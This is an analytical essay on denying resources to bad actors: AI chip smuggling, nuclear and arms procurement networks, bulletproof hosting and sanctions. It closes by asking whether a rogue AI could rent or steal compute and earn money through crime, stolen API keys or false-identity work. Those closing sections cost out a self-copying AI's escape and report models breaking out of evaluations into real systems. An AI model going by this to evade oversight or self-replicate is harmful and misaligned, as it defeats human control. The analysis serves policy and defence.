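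American prosecutors describe this arrangement in an indictment of the owner of a small Californian computer company, reported in *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (Los Angeles Times, 2026). In charges that remain unproven, they allege that he told manufacturers his servers were for customers in Malaysia and Singapore, then used forwarders to send them on to China. One order, worth about $7.6 million, was for 27 servers containing Nvidia H100 chips. The packing list gave Kuala Lumpur as the destination, but an alleged accomplice soon emailed a Malaysian official that all 27 had gone to China. Prosecutors value the scheme at more than $300 million.

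Two Malaysian shipping companies paid the Californian firm more than $176 million in 2024, so the banks evidently didn't stop the trade. But the bank records became evidence, as those of the 2001 hijackers had. The charges include conspiracy to launder money.

A manufacturer, like a bank, may have little reason to look closely at a profitable customer. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, argues in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) that American law rewards firms for doing the minimum. An exporter commits a crime only if it breaks the rules wilfully, and officials have reportedly been reluctant to impose civil penalties on firms that break them unknowingly.

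### The A. Q. Khan network

The Pakistani metallurgist Abdul Qadeer Khan ran the best-known network of this kind. In the 1970s he worked for a Dutch company involved in enriching uranium with centrifuges, machines that spin at high speed to concentrate the type of uranium used in bombs. When he returned to Pakistan, he brought centrifuge designs and knew who made the parts. Pakistan then bought much of what it needed from European firms, often as separate components that looked like ordinary industrial goods.

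From the late 1980s, Khan and his associates sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. A Malaysian engineering company made thousands of centrifuge parts for Libya and later said it had thought they were for the oil and gas industry. Trading companies in Dubai handled orders and shipments. Most of the companies involved had real businesses, which made the orders look normal.

Intelligence services exposed the network after getting information from inside it. In October 2003, German and Italian authorities diverted a German-owned ship, the *BBC China*, on its way from Dubai to Libya, and found crates of centrifuge parts on board. Libya was already in secret talks with Britain and the United States and renounced its nuclear weapons programme that December. Khan confessed on Pakistani television in February 2004.

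Export controls didn't prevent Pakistan from testing nuclear weapons in 1998, but they seem to have hindered its customers, Iran and Libya, more. Iran obtained centrifuge drawings and parts in 1987 but did not announce that it had enriched uranium until 2006, and its officials complained to inspectors that some of the parts were of poor quality. Libya spent years buying equipment and never had a working enrichment plant. It's hard to say how much the controls contributed to this. Libya was short of skilled engineers, so even a complete set of good parts might not have been enough, and Iran's progress also depended on its politics and on negotiations with Europe.

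### Electronics for Russia's weapons

After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the United States, the European Union and their allies restricted sales of the electronics Russia needed for its weapons. Much of the trade then went through other countries. CNAS cites a Nikkei Asia analysis of customs data, which found that shipments of American chips from China to Russia rose from $51 million in 2021 to more than $570 million in 2022.

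This looks like displacement, but we can't calculate a displacement rate from the two figures because they leave out the direct sales that Russia lost. The figures also combine changes in price and quantity. If Russian buyers had paid 50% more per chip in 2022, the $570 million would have bought chips worth $380 million at 2021 prices, which is still more than seven times the 2021 figure. Russia would have received far more chips through China, but it would also have spent $190 million on the markup.

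At least one deal suggests that the extra cost can be small. CNAS cites a Bloomberg report that an Indian pharmaceutical company sent Russia nearly 9,000 AI chips worth $300 million in six months, or about $33,000 per chip. The price in the Californian case was about $35,000 per chip, if each server held the usual eight. The two cases may have involved different chip models, and a value declared to customs may leave out the Russian buyer's payments to middlemen.

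Investigators have also found Western electronics in Russian missiles and drones recovered in Ukraine. Parts made after the restrictions began show that the supply continued, while older ones may have come from stock. Investigators can't tell from the parts how much the weapons factories paid for them, how long they waited or how many weapons they couldn't build.

Many of these parts are cheap, widely sold and used in civilian products, so they are hard to deny to a sanctioned state. Raising their price may also do little to limit weapons production. If a missile costs $1 million and contains $5,000 worth of foreign chips, tripling the price of the chips adds only 1% to the missile's cost. A delay could matter much more, because one missing chip can hold up the whole missile. If engineers replace the chip with a worse one, the missile may be less accurate or fail more often.

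### How many AI chips reach China

Advanced AI chips look easier to deny because Nvidia dominates the market, each chip costs tens of thousands of dollars, and training a large AI model takes thousands of them. The United States restricted sales of the best chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later.

CNAS estimates that smugglers brought about 140,000 AI chips into China in 2024, with a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. At its median estimate, smuggled chips would make up 10% of the computing capacity for training AI that China acquired that year (range 1% to 40%). CNAS (2023) had guessed that smugglers would bring in only hundreds of chips in 2023, or perhaps a few thousand.

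Nobody has counted the chips, so CNAS estimated the number of sellers and how much each sold, and modelled front companies that pose as cloud-computing providers. It based its assumptions largely on press reports. It also found 132 listings for restricted chips on Chinese websites, though some were probably fake.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development, published a newer estimate in *Diversion and resale* (2026). It estimates that the equivalent of 660,000 H100s had been smuggled by the end of 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The middle figure is about a third of all the AI computing power in China. Epoch AI combined a model of the Chinese resale market, based partly on CNAS's model, with a list of known and alleged cases of diversion.

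The result depends heavily on how many cases remain hidden. Epoch AI assumes that journalists and investigators have detected about a quarter of the diverted chips, but considers anything from 10% to 80% plausible. The cases on its list total about 282,000 H100 equivalents. If every allegation were true, this would imply 2.8 million in total at a detection rate of 10%, or about 350,000 at 80%. Epoch AI then adjusts for false allegations and for chips that never reached China.

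The 25% detection rate for smuggled chips can't be compared with the 0.1% to 1.1% of criminal money that authorities seize, because investigators usually detect the chips after the buyer already has them. CNAS's and Epoch AI's estimates also rely on many of the same news reports, so they support each other less than they seem to.

### The American prosecutions

The largest case involves servers made by Super Micro, a Californian company. In March 2026 prosecutors charged one of its co-founders, a sales manager and a contractor. According to AP's *3 men are charged with conspiring to smuggle US artificial intelligence* (2026), prosecutors allege that the three arranged for a company in South-East Asia to order $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, and that at least $510 million worth went to China. Prosecutors also allege that most of the servers ended up there, so the true figure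 may be much higher.

The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* reports that the contractor has pleaded guilty to four counts. The co-founder has pleaded not guilty, and the sales manager remains at large. Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro.

In November 2025, prosecutors charged four people with sending hundreds of Nvidia chips to China through a company called Janford Realtor. Maruccia reports in *Federal authorities take down criminal network smuggling Nvidia GPUs to China* that Janford paid one alleged supplier $2 million. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) reports that Janford had never completed a property deal. The article covers five American prosecutions with 14 defendants in total.

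Another large set of missing chips has not led to charges. Megaspeed, a cloud-computing company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, but Nvidia's records of Megaspeed's sites accounted for only about 86,000, according to Bloomberg figures quoted by Epoch AI. The United States put Megaspeed and six affiliates on its Entity List in November 2026 (Stanciuc, *US blacklists Megaspeed*, 2026). The next month, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee that his company had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled the chips to China, but he conceded that other buyers had smuggled Nvidia chips there (The Korea Times, *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing*, 2026).

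### What the chip controls cost Chinese buyers

CNAS reports that in 2024 smuggled chips cost little more than chips bought legally in the United States and arrived within weeks. Epoch AI's cases suggest a larger premium. In one deal, middlemen paid about $50 million for roughly 2,000 chips and resold them for $103 million. In another, they paid $180 million for 4,800 chips and resold them for $230 million.

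Chinese buyers paid about $50,000 per chip in both deals. The markup was 106% in the first deal and 28% in the second, mainly because the middlemen in the first paid much less for their chips. The $50,000 price is about 40% more than the $35,000 that the Californian company allegedly paid the manufacturer. At that premium, a buyer with $1 billion gets 20,000 chips instead of about 28,000.

The controls can therefore reduce the computing power a buyer gets for its money by nearly a third, even if nobody seizes any chips. This reduction applies only to smuggled chips. Chinese developers also bought chips made in China and the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed to comply with the American rules. Those chips were lower in quality, a loss that any count of smuggled chips leaves out.

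Epoch AI's figures imply that China had only about 9% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, including smuggled chips. The Center for AI Safety, which campaigns for stricter controls, says Huawei can make only 200,000 AI chips a year and that DeepSeek's chief executive has called the American controls the biggest barrier to Chinese progress. The controls have therefore probably hurt Chinese developers more by keeping chips from them than by making them pay smugglers' markups. How much more is uncertain, because nobody knows how many chips they would have bought in an open market.

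In late 2025 the United States began to allow sales to China of the H200, a better chip than the H20. Head Topics' *US Adds AI Chip License Rules for Five Nations* cites licensing data from a congressional committee showing that officials approved nearly 900,000 AI chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026. That is more than six times CNAS's estimate for a whole year of smuggling, though the chips differ in power and approval doesn't guarantee delivery. Stopping smuggling would matter much less if Chinese companies could buy that many chips legally.

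### Why goods can be easier to deny than money

Unlike money, which can cross a border as an entry in a bank's books or a cryptocurrency ledger, servers have to be physically shipped. Companies lawfully ship heavy servers across borders every day, so weight is less of an obstacle to smuggling than Huang implied when he pointed out that Nvidia's Grace Blackwell system weighed nearly 1.8 tonnes and wouldn't fit in a backpack. The space and power that servers need after delivery are harder to hide. According to the Super Micro indictment, the company that ordered the servers had nowhere near enough capacity to store or use them all. A seller that checked the company's buildings and power supply could have noticed this, but a bank can't tell from a payment whether a customer has room for the goods.

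Serial numbers also make goods easier to trace than cash. A manufacturer can record where each chip is supposed to be and send someone to check. But prosecutors say the Super Micro defendants showed inspectors dummy servers after the real ones had gone to China. Inspectors are also scarce. CNAS found that a single American export control officer covered South-East Asia and Australasia. It put the American government's 2024 budget for enforcing all export controls at $55 million, compared with likely profits of $140 million from three reported cases of chip smuggling.

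Some equipment also depends on its maker after the sale. A machine tool may be useless without a particular spare part, which the manufacturer can refuse to supply. Nvidia says it provides no support or repairs for smuggled chips. This should make the chips less reliable, but the owner of a large data centre can buy spares to replace any that fail.

Having few manufacturers makes a product easier to deny to buyers, but only until it is first resold. Nvidia can refuse a Chinese buyer, but thousands of other companies can buy its chips and resell them, and Epoch AI notes that selling restricted chips is legal inside China. Nvidia's CEO, Jensen Huang, blamed smuggling on "our customers' customers' customer". By the time chips reached that customer, Nvidia and the companies in between had long since been paid.

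In November 2026 the United States began requiring licences for advanced chips sent to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. ANI's *US Imposes New Restrictions on AI Chip Exports to Five Key Countries* reports that officials chose these countries because of a higher risk of diversion. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that companies with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter reports the sale. In the Californian case, naming a customer in Malaysia allegedly avoided the need for a licence, but it no longer would. Smugglers could switch to a country that isn't on the list, though they would need new front companies there.

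### Checking where a chip is

CNAS proposes that chips should be able to prove that they are not in China. One way is to time a chip's reply to a message from a computer in a known place. The chip signs its reply with a secret key. No signal can travel faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. A slow connection can make the chip seem farther away than it is, but never nearer.

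*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) compares advanced chips to uranium and supports location features to help states keep the chips from terrorist groups and small hostile states. The Chip Security Act, a bill in Congress that would require location checks, has support from both parties. Nvidia's CEO, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee that the company had already deployed a tool called Fleet Intelligence to help detect smuggling, according to Global Times' *Nvidia CEO says company's responsibility is to 'comply fully' with US policy* (2026).

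Opponents worry that a function that reports to an outsider gives hackers another way in. Foreign customers may also suspect that the American government could use it to spy on them or switch off their chips. If they buy from other makers instead, the United States loses some of its power to deny chips. CNAS's proposal would only confirm a chip's location, not disable the chip, though critics of "kill switches" sometimes assume it goes further.

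The checks could also fail. Someone who extracts a chip's secret key could use it to respond from another place. Smugglers could keep their chips offline, but an honest company with strict security rules might do the same, so a missing response doesn't prove that a chip is in China. Even a chip that really is in Malaysia may be doing work for a customer in Beijing, a problem that separate rules on remote access are meant to address.

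Location checks would also usually reveal a theft or diversion only after it had happened. They would be most useful against a front company that orders repeatedly. If a buyer's first 1,000 chips disappeared, the manufacturer could refuse to sell it the next 1,000. The company in the Super Micro case placed orders over two years, so an early warning might have stopped most of them. The checks would usually come too late to stop a customer that needed only one shipment.

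## Hosting and computing sold without identity checks

A buyer who can't import AI chips may still be able to rent them, and a renter needs no building, power supply or front company to accept delivery. Criminals have rented ordinary servers for decades. Police and sanctions have closed many of the firms that rent to them, but the customers could usually find other cheap servers quickly. Computers that can run a large AI model are scarcer and far more expensive, so they should be harder to replace. But one copy of such a model needs so few chips that it might go unnoticed.

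### What makes a host bulletproof

Hosting companies rent out servers connected to the internet, and "bulletproof" hosting companies knowingly ignore complaints and legal demands about their customers. Suppose a bank finds copies of its login page, made to steal passwords, on servers at four hosting companies and complains to each.

- The bulletproof host warns its customer, perhaps moves the page to a new address, and keeps it online.
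- The negligent host doesn't read the complaint for a week, then removes the page.
- The privacy host won't tell the bank who the customer is, but it obeys a court that orders it to hand over its records and take the page down.
- The cloud firm that asks for no identity removes the page within an hour. It can't say who put it there, because it asked only for an email address and a payment.

The Dutch police separate firms that help criminals unwittingly ("bad hosting") from those that do so on purpose, according to Cybernews' *Bulletproof hosting provider taken offline in crackdown*. Outsiders can find it hard to tell a lazy company from a complicit one. TechRadar's *FBI leads action to shut down Virtualine bulletproof service* points out that some customers, such as publishers in countries with heavy censorship, have good reasons to want a host that resists pressure.

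Some hosts openly advertise that they ignore abuse. Virtualine, a Russian-speaking provider, told a hacking forum in 2025 that it had "ignored more abuse than your last three therapists", according to the US Department of Justice's *"Bulletproof" website domain seized in international law enforcement operation* (2026).

Checking identities and acting on complaints are separate practices. A host may know who its customers are and still ignore complaints about them, and a host that checks no identities may cut customers off after the first complaint. A criminal whose activity draws complaints needs a bulletproof host, meaning one that ignores them. If the activity draws no complaints, a host that doesn't check identities may be enough.

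### Why these hosts last

CISA's *Bulletproof Defense* (2025), guidance that the American cybersecurity agency issued with partners in five other countries, explains that bulletproof hosts increasingly resell capacity they lease or steal from lawful hosting firms, data centres and cloud companies. A lawful firm may see only a reseller that pays its bills, and there may be several resellers between the firm and the criminal.

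Other networks could block the traffic, but each way of doing so has a drawback. Every large network on the internet has an identifying number, and blocking everything under that number also cuts off the lawful customers who share the network. If the host has its own number, it can get a new one within two to five business days and move its addresses to it.

Many operators also live in countries that won't arrest them for crimes against foreigners. Their servers are often elsewhere, because customers want fast connections to Europe and America. Police can therefore seize the servers more easily than they can arrest the operators.

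### McColo and the fall in spam

Early bulletproof hosts were easier to isolate because they ran their own networks. McColo, based in San Jose, California, housed the servers that criminals used to control several large botnets, which are networks of infected computers. The infected computers sent spam according to instructions from those servers.

On 11 November 2008, two networks that connected McColo to the rest of the internet cut it off after the journalist Brian Krebs showed them evidence about its customers. Worldwide spam fell by roughly two thirds almost immediately, though estimates varied. Spam returned to about its earlier level by the following spring.

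The botnets survived because their operators still controlled hundreds of thousands of infected computers and needed only a new place to send orders from. McColo briefly regained a connection through another network a few days later, and the operators of one botnet used it to move their controls abroad.

If spam fell by two thirds and then climbed steadily back over four months, the shutdown still prevented about 40 days' worth of it, and it took only a decision by two companies. But the tactic depended on many criminals using one host with few connections, and later hosts spread their customers out.

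### MaxiDed's own records

In May 2018, Dutch and Thai police shut down MaxiDed, a large bulletproof host registered in Dominica, and seized its databases. *Platforms in Everything* (Noroozian, Koenders and colleagues, 2019) uses those databases to study more than seven years of orders, prices and payments. Earlier researchers mostly had to infer from the outside how such hosts worked.

MaxiDed ran a marketplace and owned no network of its own. On the marketplace, 14 merchants offered servers from 394 lawful hosting companies, and many of the offers were copied from those companies' public listings. MaxiDed found the customers, handled the payments and kept 20% of each sale. Customers saw only the MaxiDed name, and the lawful companies generally didn't know MaxiDed was involved.

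About 6,800 customers bought servers from MaxiDed, and two thirds of them bought at least one on which it openly allowed some form of abuse. These servers were cheap. The median physical server cost $146 a month if it allowed abuse and $95 if it didn't. For a virtual server, which is a share of a physical one, the medians were $35 and $25. Servers that allowed the riskiest activities cost more, with a median of $174.

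The low prices make sense because MaxiDed offered little protection. Customers paid in advance and bore the loss if the lawful company shut a server down, so they rented for shorter periods when they planned something riskier. In the riskiest category, the usual lease was 31 days, and about 19% of servers went offline early, with a median loss of six days. As a group, these customers therefore lost only around 4% of their rent to enforcement, though those whose servers were shut down also had to set up again.

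Noroozian and colleagues looked for chokepoints and found few that outsiders could have used:

- Fifteen of the lawful companies supplied half of the abuse-tolerant servers that MaxiDed sold, but the merchants could have switched to hundreds of others.
- Two merchants offered 89% of those servers. Stopping them would have hurt MaxiDed badly, but nobody could identify them without its internal records.
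- Most of the early revenue came through one payment company, WebMoney. MaxiDed later gave up PayPal and added cryptocurrencies, which made payments harder to block.

Profit looked like a more promising target. MaxiDed took in $3.4 million over the whole period and kept about $280,000, before paying for staff, offices and equipment. A 9% rise in its recorded costs would have wiped that out. The researchers conclude that even a small increase in operating costs might have made the business unsustainable.

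That conclusion is doubtful for MaxiDed itself, which lost about $306,000 in 2017 and was still open when the police arrived the next year. Its owners also used servers rented through MaxiDed to run a file-sharing site that was a major distributor of child sexual abuse material. The site made about $4.4 million and never paid its $400,000 hosting bill. The owners could afford to run the host at a loss because it supplied their more profitable business. Higher costs might work better against a host whose owners have no such income from another business.

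MaxiDed's customers bought only about a fifth of the abuse-tolerant server packages on offer, so demand limited the business more than supply did. The records cover one company and end in 2018, but the official guidance of 2025 describes much the same reselling.

### Sanctions on hosts in 2025

In February 2025, Britain, the United States and Australia sanctioned Zservers, a Russian host that had served the ransomware group LockBit. Britain also listed six of its employees and XHOST, its British front company. The aim was resource denial. In the UK government's *New UK sanctions target Russian cybercrime network*, the security minister, Dan Jarvis, described it as "denying cybercriminals the tools of their trade".

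A Russian host with no assets in Britain loses little from a British asset freeze. The sanctions matter more to the lawful companies that supply it with servers and connections, because they now risk a penalty if they continue. But they can stop only if they recognise the customer, so the host can order through a front company, as a sanctioned buyer of missile parts can.

The United States sanctioned Aeza, another Russian host, in July 2025. By November, American officials were accusing it of changing its brand and moving its infrastructure through front companies such as Hypercore, according to Digital Watch's *Trilateral sanctions target Media Land for supporting ransomware groups*. The United States and Britain then sanctioned Hypercore, more than four months after the sanctions on Aeza. On the same day, the United States, Britain and Australia sanctioned Media Land, a third Russian host,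 along with three of its leaders and three related companies, according to the Associated Press' *New sanctions target Russian web hosting service over suspected ransomware operations* (2025).

There is less evidence about what happened to Zservers and Media Land afterwards. Dutch police seized 127 of Zservers' machines in the week of the sanctions, so any disruption to Zservers can't be attributed to the sanctions alone.

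The official guidance came out on the day of the Media Land sanctions. In it, the agencies ask internet providers to collect and verify customers' identities before leasing them capacity, for example by requiring a one-cent payment from a bank account. They also suggest that providers write a shared code of conduct into their contracts with each other and block a network's malicious addresses for a set period, such as 90 days, until its operator removes the abusers. The agencies hope this will push criminals towards hosts that answer complaints. But the guidance is voluntary, and a provider that ignores it can gain customers from providers that follow it.

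### Seizures in 2026

The hosting provider Stark Industries appeared two weeks before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine and became a frequent source of cyberattacks linked to Russia. The EU sanctioned its owners in May 2025, but news of the plan had leaked almost two weeks earlier. In that time, Stark's assets moved to a Dutch company, WorkTitans, according to KrebsOnSecurity (2026). The sanctions also left out MIRhosting, a Dutch firm that provided Stark's remaining connection to the internet.

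The security company GreyNoise found a "seamless migration" of malicious activity from Stark's old network to WorkTitans between August and November 2025, according to Tech Times' *Dutch FIOD Seizes 800 Servers of Bulletproof Hoster Powering Russian Cyberattacks* (2026).

In May 2026, Dutch investigators arrested the two men behind WorkTitans and MIRhosting and seized more than 800 servers. Customers received a message that their data was lost. One of the men, Andrey Nesterenko, denies evading sanctions and says the equipment was transferred before they began. No court has ruled yet. According to Help Net Security's *Authorities seize 800 servers used for cyberattacks and disinformation*, the investigators say only that a significant part of the equipment changed hands around the time of the EU sanctions listing. KrebsOnSecurity also reports that the transfer came before the sanctions. If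 that is right, the EU sanctioned a company that had already handed over its equipment.

Seizing the servers evidently did more damage than the sanctions listing. The seizure was possible because the servers were in the Netherlands, but it came a year after the sanctions. The order was reversed for First VPN Service, which hid the locations of ransomware attackers. European police took down its equipment in May 2026, and the United States sanctioned it in July, according to SC Media's *U.S. sanctions VPN provider and cryptor seller for aiding ransomware gangs* (2026). Taking down the equipment first at least gives the target less warning.

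The largest recent action was against the bulletproof host Virtualine. In October 2026 the FBI seized its main web address, and Dutch police took dozens of physical servers from a data centre in Limburg, taking hundreds of virtual servers offline. *Officials seize domain of top bulletproof hosting provider Virtualine* (Kapko, 2026) reports TRM Labs's calculation that Virtualine had received almost a fifth of the identifiably criminal cryptocurrency paid to bulletproof hosts that year. Nearly 44% of Virtualine's direct payments came from a Russian drug marketplace.

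Virtualine had sold an extra plan to move customers' servers to an unrelated shell company after a police request. Within hours of the seizure, it wrote in a letter posted at a second web address that it could rebrand and continue operating, perhaps within a day. Parts of its network were still reachable, but so few other networks were carrying its traffic that it was probably in serious trouble, according to Help Net Security's *FBI seizes Virtualine, bulletproof hosting provider that promised to shield criminals* (2026). Police had announced no arrests.

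The seizure may be more useful for gathering intelligence than for denying customers hosting. The Dutch police obtained data on more than 3,000 customers. TechRadar doubts the data's value because such hosts seldom ask for real names, but investigators may still be able to trace some customers through their blockchain payments.

The security company Silent Push counted 50 bulletproof hosts that lost their network numbers in the 12 months before the Virtualine seizure. If each got a new number within a week, it lost at most about 2% of the year's operating time. Nobody seems to have measured how many of their customers gave up, which would show whether the losses kept anyone from getting hosting.

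### What a large AI model needs

A virtual server at $35 a month is enough to send orders to a botnet, because the task takes very little computing. But a large AI model needs accelerators, the specialised chips that do its calculations, with enough memory to hold its parameters, the numbers it learned in training.

A model with one trillion parameters, each stored in one byte, takes up 1,000 gigabytes. An Nvidia H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the operator needs at least 13 chips, and in practice probably two servers with eight each. At $35,000 per chip, the price in the Californian smuggling case, 16 chips cost $560,000. Newer chips have more memory, so one server of eight may be enough. Compressing the parameters also reduces the number of chips needed, though it can make the model less capable.

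Training such a model takes thousands of chips working together for weeks or months. Running it takes far fewer, and an AI system that had copied itself out of a laboratory would need chips to run on before it needed any for training. A small model with 20 billion parameters, stored the same way, fits on a single high-end gaming card.

### Small GPU clouds and peer-to-peer markets

Accelerators are often called GPUs, after the graphics processors they developed from. A few very large companies own most of them, but many smaller clouds also rent them out. On peer-to-peer markets, owners offer their own machines, from a gaming computer at home to a rack in a data centre. The market finds customers and handles payment for a fee, much as MaxiDed did for its merchants.

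No public survey appears to show how many chips these businesses hold or how many of the businesses verify their customers. Some open an account for anyone with an email address and a means of payment, and some accept cryptocurrency. These practices make them similar to the fourth host in the bank example, but don't make them bulletproof. They have a commercial reason to be careful, because thieves rent GPUs with stolen cards and the provider loses the money when the cardholder disputes the charge. Prepayment in cryptocurrency removes that risk, so the provider has less reason to ask who the customer is.

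Epoch AI's estimates for China imply that the world had computing power equal to about 22 million H100s at the end of 2025. If 0.1% of that were available without an identity check, it would equal about 22,000 H100s. The 0.1% is an assumption and could be wrong by a factor of ten either way.

Much of the hardware on peer-to-peer markets is also poorly suited to a large model. Gaming cards commonly have 24 gigabytes of memory, so the trillion-parameter model would need at least 42 of them. If the cards are in different homes, the data for each word or part of a word has to pass through all 42 in turn. At 20 milliseconds per step, that takes 0.84 seconds, whereas a good server can produce dozens of words or parts of words per second. The system could work on many requests at once, but each would be slow, and one owner switching off a computer could interrupt them all.

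### Whether AI computing could escape in the same way

Resellers can lease accelerators as easily as ordinary servers, and a front company can pose as a cloud provider. Uncooperative countries also have some chips. The nearly 9,000 that reportedly reached Russia through an Indian company could run more than 500 copies of the trillion-parameter model at 16 chips each. However, a Russian host might not want a rogue AI as a customer. Russian hosts have been fairly safe while their customers attacked foreigners, but an AI system that nobody controlled might seem a threat at home.

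Replacing lost capacity should be harder for a rogue AI than it was for MaxiDed's customers, who could choose from thousands of unsold packages. An owner who has paid $280,000 for an eight-chip server has a strong reason to keep it rented, so few may be free at any moment. Moving the model itself is quick, because copying 1,000 gigabytes over a one-gigabit-per-second connection takes a little over two hours.

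The first shutdown might take much longer, though. Action against a host usually starts with a complaint from someone who was attacked, defrauded or spammed. A model running on a rented GPU server may harm nobody directly. If it attacks someone through a cheap server elsewhere, the victim will complain about that server, and the GPU provider may never hear of it. Without identity checks or some knowledge of what its customers are running, the provider would have no reason to treat the model's account differently from that of a start-up that pays on time.

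This depends heavily on how much computing a customer wants. If 22,000 chips were available without checks, one copy of the AI running on 16 of them would use less than 0.1% of the supply. A thousand copies would need almost three quarters of it, and a training run on 10,000 chips would need nearly half, connected in one place. Few small providers could supply the chips for such a training run, and those that could would probably want to know who was paying.

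## Whether money would be the binding constraint on a rogue AI

The hope that financial controls could stop a rogue AI, one that operates outside anyone's control, rests on a short argument:

1. A rogue AI needs computing power.
2. It has to pay for that computing power.
3. If banks and other payment services refuse it, it can't earn or steal enough money to pay.
4. So cutting off its money would stop it.

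A rogue AI would need computing power, but how much depends on what it is trying to do. It might use computers that somebody else pays for, or get enough money without having its own bank account.

### Three levels of need

A rogue AI's least demanding goal is to keep one copy of itself running. Growing to thousands of copies takes far more computing power. The most demanding goal is to train a new and better model as its successor.

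EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that in mid-October 2026 an index of completed rentals put the price of an Nvidia H100 chip at $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised price was $3.53. Nebius, a cloud company, raised its on-demand price to $4.50 that month, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*. A model with a trillion parameters needs about 16 H100s, or eight if it is compressed.

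| Yearly rent | At $2.74 | At $3.53 | At $4.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One copy on 8 chips | $192,000 | $247,000 | $315,000 |
| One copy on 16 chips | $384,000 | $495,000 | $631,000 |
| 1,000 copies on 16 chips each | $384 million | $495 million | $631 million |

A rogue AI would probably pay close to the advertised prices, because the index gives more weight to large rentals. But the table may overstate the cost of getting work done. One copy can work on many tasks at once, so a rogue AI might do the work of 1,000 employees with far fewer than 1,000 sets of chips.

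Newer chips also do more work for the money. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian news report on an estimate by Epoch AI, says that Nvidia's GB300 can handle eight times as many tasks for AI agents as the older H200. Nebius charges $9.50 an hour for the closely related B300, about 1.8 times the $5.40 it charges for the H200. If the B300 performs like the GB300, it does about 4.5 times as much work per dollar as the H200. The true figure may be only half that, because the GB300 reached about half its calculated speed when Epoch AI checked its estimate on a real model.

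The rent for a training run could be lower than the rent for 1,000 copies. Renting 10,000 H100s for 90 days at $2.74 an hour would cost about $59 million. This illustrative figure leaves out failed experiments and the cost of data. Leading developers use much larger clusters, and a rogue AI would still have to find a willing provider among the few companies with enough connected chips.

These sums are small compared with the proceeds of online crime. A rogue AI would have to bring in about $519 million a year to pay $384 million in rent after a 26% laundering fee, the median for cybercrime. That is about 1% of the FATF's figure of $51 billion for fraud and scams on blockchains in 2024. After similar deductions, North Korea would have kept a little over $1 billion from the Bybit theft, enough to cover the rent for 1,000 copies for more than two and a half years. But a state backed the Bybit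 thieves, and few criminal groups have ever stolen that much.

One copy of the AI needs only about a thousandth as much money, so its budget is closer to that of the three men plotting to bomb a railway station than to that of an armed group with a payroll.

### Computing power that somebody else pays for

In March 2026, attackers stole a key that METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, used to access models on a developer's computers. The attackers were outsiders, not AI agents. METR (2026) says that they used the key for three weeks and consumed credits worth about $600,000. That sum would have rented 16 H100s for about 19 months.

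But a stolen API key is less useful to a rogue AI than a server. The key lets its holder send requests to the developer's model, but not run a different model on the developer's chips. It could keep a rogue AI going only if that AI was a program that worked by sending requests to the developer's model, and the developer could stop such a program by cancelling the key.

METR was also an unusually easy victim. Its staff were used to tests that consumed huge amounts of computing, and the developer had provided the credits for free, so there was no bill to alarm anyone. METR could not set a spending limit on the key, though it has since added spending alerts where it can. A company that paid for its own usage would probably have noticed sooner.

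AI systems have also broken into real computers themselves. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a test of their hacking skills and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*, they combined several methods of attack, including stolen credentials, to solve the problem they had been set. Anthropic then reviewed its own tests and reported three incidents in which a Claude model gained unauthorised access to an organisation's real systems (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). The Institute for Security and Technology puts the number of test runs reviewed at 141,006, or about one incident per 47,000 runs.

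These break-ins show that AI models can get into computers they have no right to use, but they are weaker evidence that a model could keep running there. The closest evidence is *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), in which Palisade Research reported that models could break into vulnerable test machines and set up working copies of themselves there. Experts interviewed for Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* were more worried about criminals using AI agents to automate known hacking techniques.

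A rogue AI that stole computing power would not have to pay for it, but would have to keep the theft hidden. The botnets that sent spam through McColo lasted because people seldom noticed that their home computers were infected, but few home computers have enough memory for a large AI model. An eight-chip server can earn its owner $192,000 a year in rent, so the owner is likely to notice if it is busy and nobody is paying. A rogue AI that rents servers and pays on time may therefore be less likely to be discovered than one that steals computing power.

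### Earning money under a false identity

North Korea has shown that people who cannot legally work for a company can still get on its payroll. Thousands of its IT workers have taken remote jobs under false or stolen identities. A UN panel of experts estimated in 2024 that they earned the country between $250 million and $600 million a year. At the lower two prices, a year's rent of the hardware for 1,000 copies would cost an amount within that range. American agencies said in 2022 that some individual workers made more than $300,000 a year, which is nearly enough to rent 16 H100s for a year.

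The workers relied on people in the countries where they claimed to live. Christina Chapman received laptops that American companies sent to their new employees and kept them online at her home in Arizona, so the workers appeared to be in the United States. According to prosecutors, the scheme used 68 stolen identities, deceived more than 300 companies and made over $17 million. In July 2025, a court sentenced Chapman to eight and a half years in prison.

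AML controls evidently didn't stop the workers' wages, because each payment looked like an ordinary salary. A rogue AI could do much of the same work, but unlike the workers, it would not be a real person who can appear on a video call, and it would have no government to provide handlers and launderers.

*Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) describes how an AI agent might manage without a bank. It would earn cryptocurrency, spend some of it on computing, and keep a reserve for bad months. Once it had saved enough, it would rent another server and start a copy of itself there. Because the agent would have no legal identity, it would depend on sellers that accept cryptocurrency.

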